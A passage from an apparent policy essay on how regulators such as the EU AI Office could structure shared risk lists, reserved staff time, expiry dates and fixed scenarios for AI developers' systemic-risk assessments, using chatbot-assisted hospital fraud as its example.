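The effect of a common list depends partly on how much legal credit developers get for covering it. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign the EU Code, while Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A regulator that wanted the list to be a minimum could withhold credit from developers that examined the four specified risks carefully but the rest carelessly. Its officials would then need to tell whether a developer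 had missed a risk through carelessness or bad luck, perhaps by testing developers on a practice case with a few known pathways planted in it.

A regulator could also ask developers to use different methods, as some software teams do. One developer might start from past incidents and another from interviews with the staff whom fraudsters deceive. The EU Code suggests a range of sources, including literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels and surveys of ordinary people, but leaves the choice to the developer, so all the developers could choose literature reviews and read the same papers. The AI Office could instead assign each developer a different lead method and rotate the methods every year, so that no developer always had the least productive one. Using different methods would make the results hard to compare, so this approach suits the open search and not the core.

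Reserving staff time for risks outside the common list deals with displacement more directly. In the earlier example, a common threat model left only 7 of a team's 20 staff for open-ended analysis. If the rules reserved 10 people's time for unlisted pathways, the company would have to hire three more people or find a quicker way to do the required work. An existing duty in the EU Code could support such a rule. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but the Code doesn't set a share for unlisted risks.

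Developers can easily log the hours they reserve for independent analysis, but it is hard to judge whether those hours were well spent. Staff could spend them on variations of the listed threats and report this as exploration. Small developers might also get little from one person working alone, and might do better to pay jointly for a team that searches for all of them. But a joint team has its own blind spots, so a regulator shouldn't let it replace every developer's own search.

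Expiry dates would make developers revisit old decisions. The Code similarly requires developers to reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six. A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, but a new kind of fraud can appear while the model stays the same. Developers must also update a report if they learn that its risk assessment is materially inaccurate, but that only helps if somebody notices the inaccuracy.

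Exclusions probably need expiry dates most. The developer that left out telephone fraud because its product only produced text was right at the time, but that reason becomes false once the product gains a voice feature. An expiry date would prompt somebody to review the exclusion. Required entries should stay in force after they expire until somebody has re-examined them, so that a real danger doesn't disappear from the list because nobody renewed it. Frequent changes to the list also make it hard to compare one year with the next. Developers can run the old and new versions of a test side by side for one round to measure how much of a change in results comes from the test.

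### What to fix, and when

A scenario that narrows developers' thinking if they see it at the start of their work can be very useful to them at the end. How much is safe to share therefore depends, for each design, on timing as well as content.

| Design | Fix before developers start | Leave open until they have submitted their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Required core and open search | Format, list of core risks, a few core scenarios and tests | Other risks, and at least one scenario of the developer's own for each core risk |
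| Separate work, then pooling | Vocabulary, format, wording of forecasting questions | Lists, scenarios, estimates |
| Capture–recapture | Vocabulary, format, rule for matching pathways | Lists and scenarios |
| Floor | Minimum list of pathways and the tests for them | Everything above the minimum |
| Different methods | Format for findings, each developer's lead method | What the method turns up |
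| Reserved effort | Share of staff time and how to count it | Where to look |
| Expiry dates | Dates, and what happens to an expired entry | Reasons for renewing or dropping it |

A common format is safe almost everywhere as long as it leaves room for answers its designers didn't expect, which the more restrictive aid in Seow's experiment did not.

Regulators need to fix some scenarios if they want to compare results and not just coverage. Analysts of the ammonia plant reached very different results when they shared only a scenario's title. A regulator could fix one scenario per core risk for the comparison and ask each developer for two or three of its own. If a developer's own scenarios regularly turned out more dangerous than the fixed one, the regulator would have good reason to replace the fixed one.

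How many fraudsters there are and what a hospital loses don't depend on whose chatbot is under test, so using common figures for them removes differences between developers' results that have nothing to do with the models. Each developer has to measure how much its own chatbot helps a fraudster, because that is what the test should find out. The common figures should come with a range. The hospital fraud costs $40 million a year if there are 1,000 fraudsters, but $12 million if there are 300 and $120 million if there are 3,000. Requiring developers to report whether their decision would change anywhere in that range would keep them from treating the middle figure as a fact.
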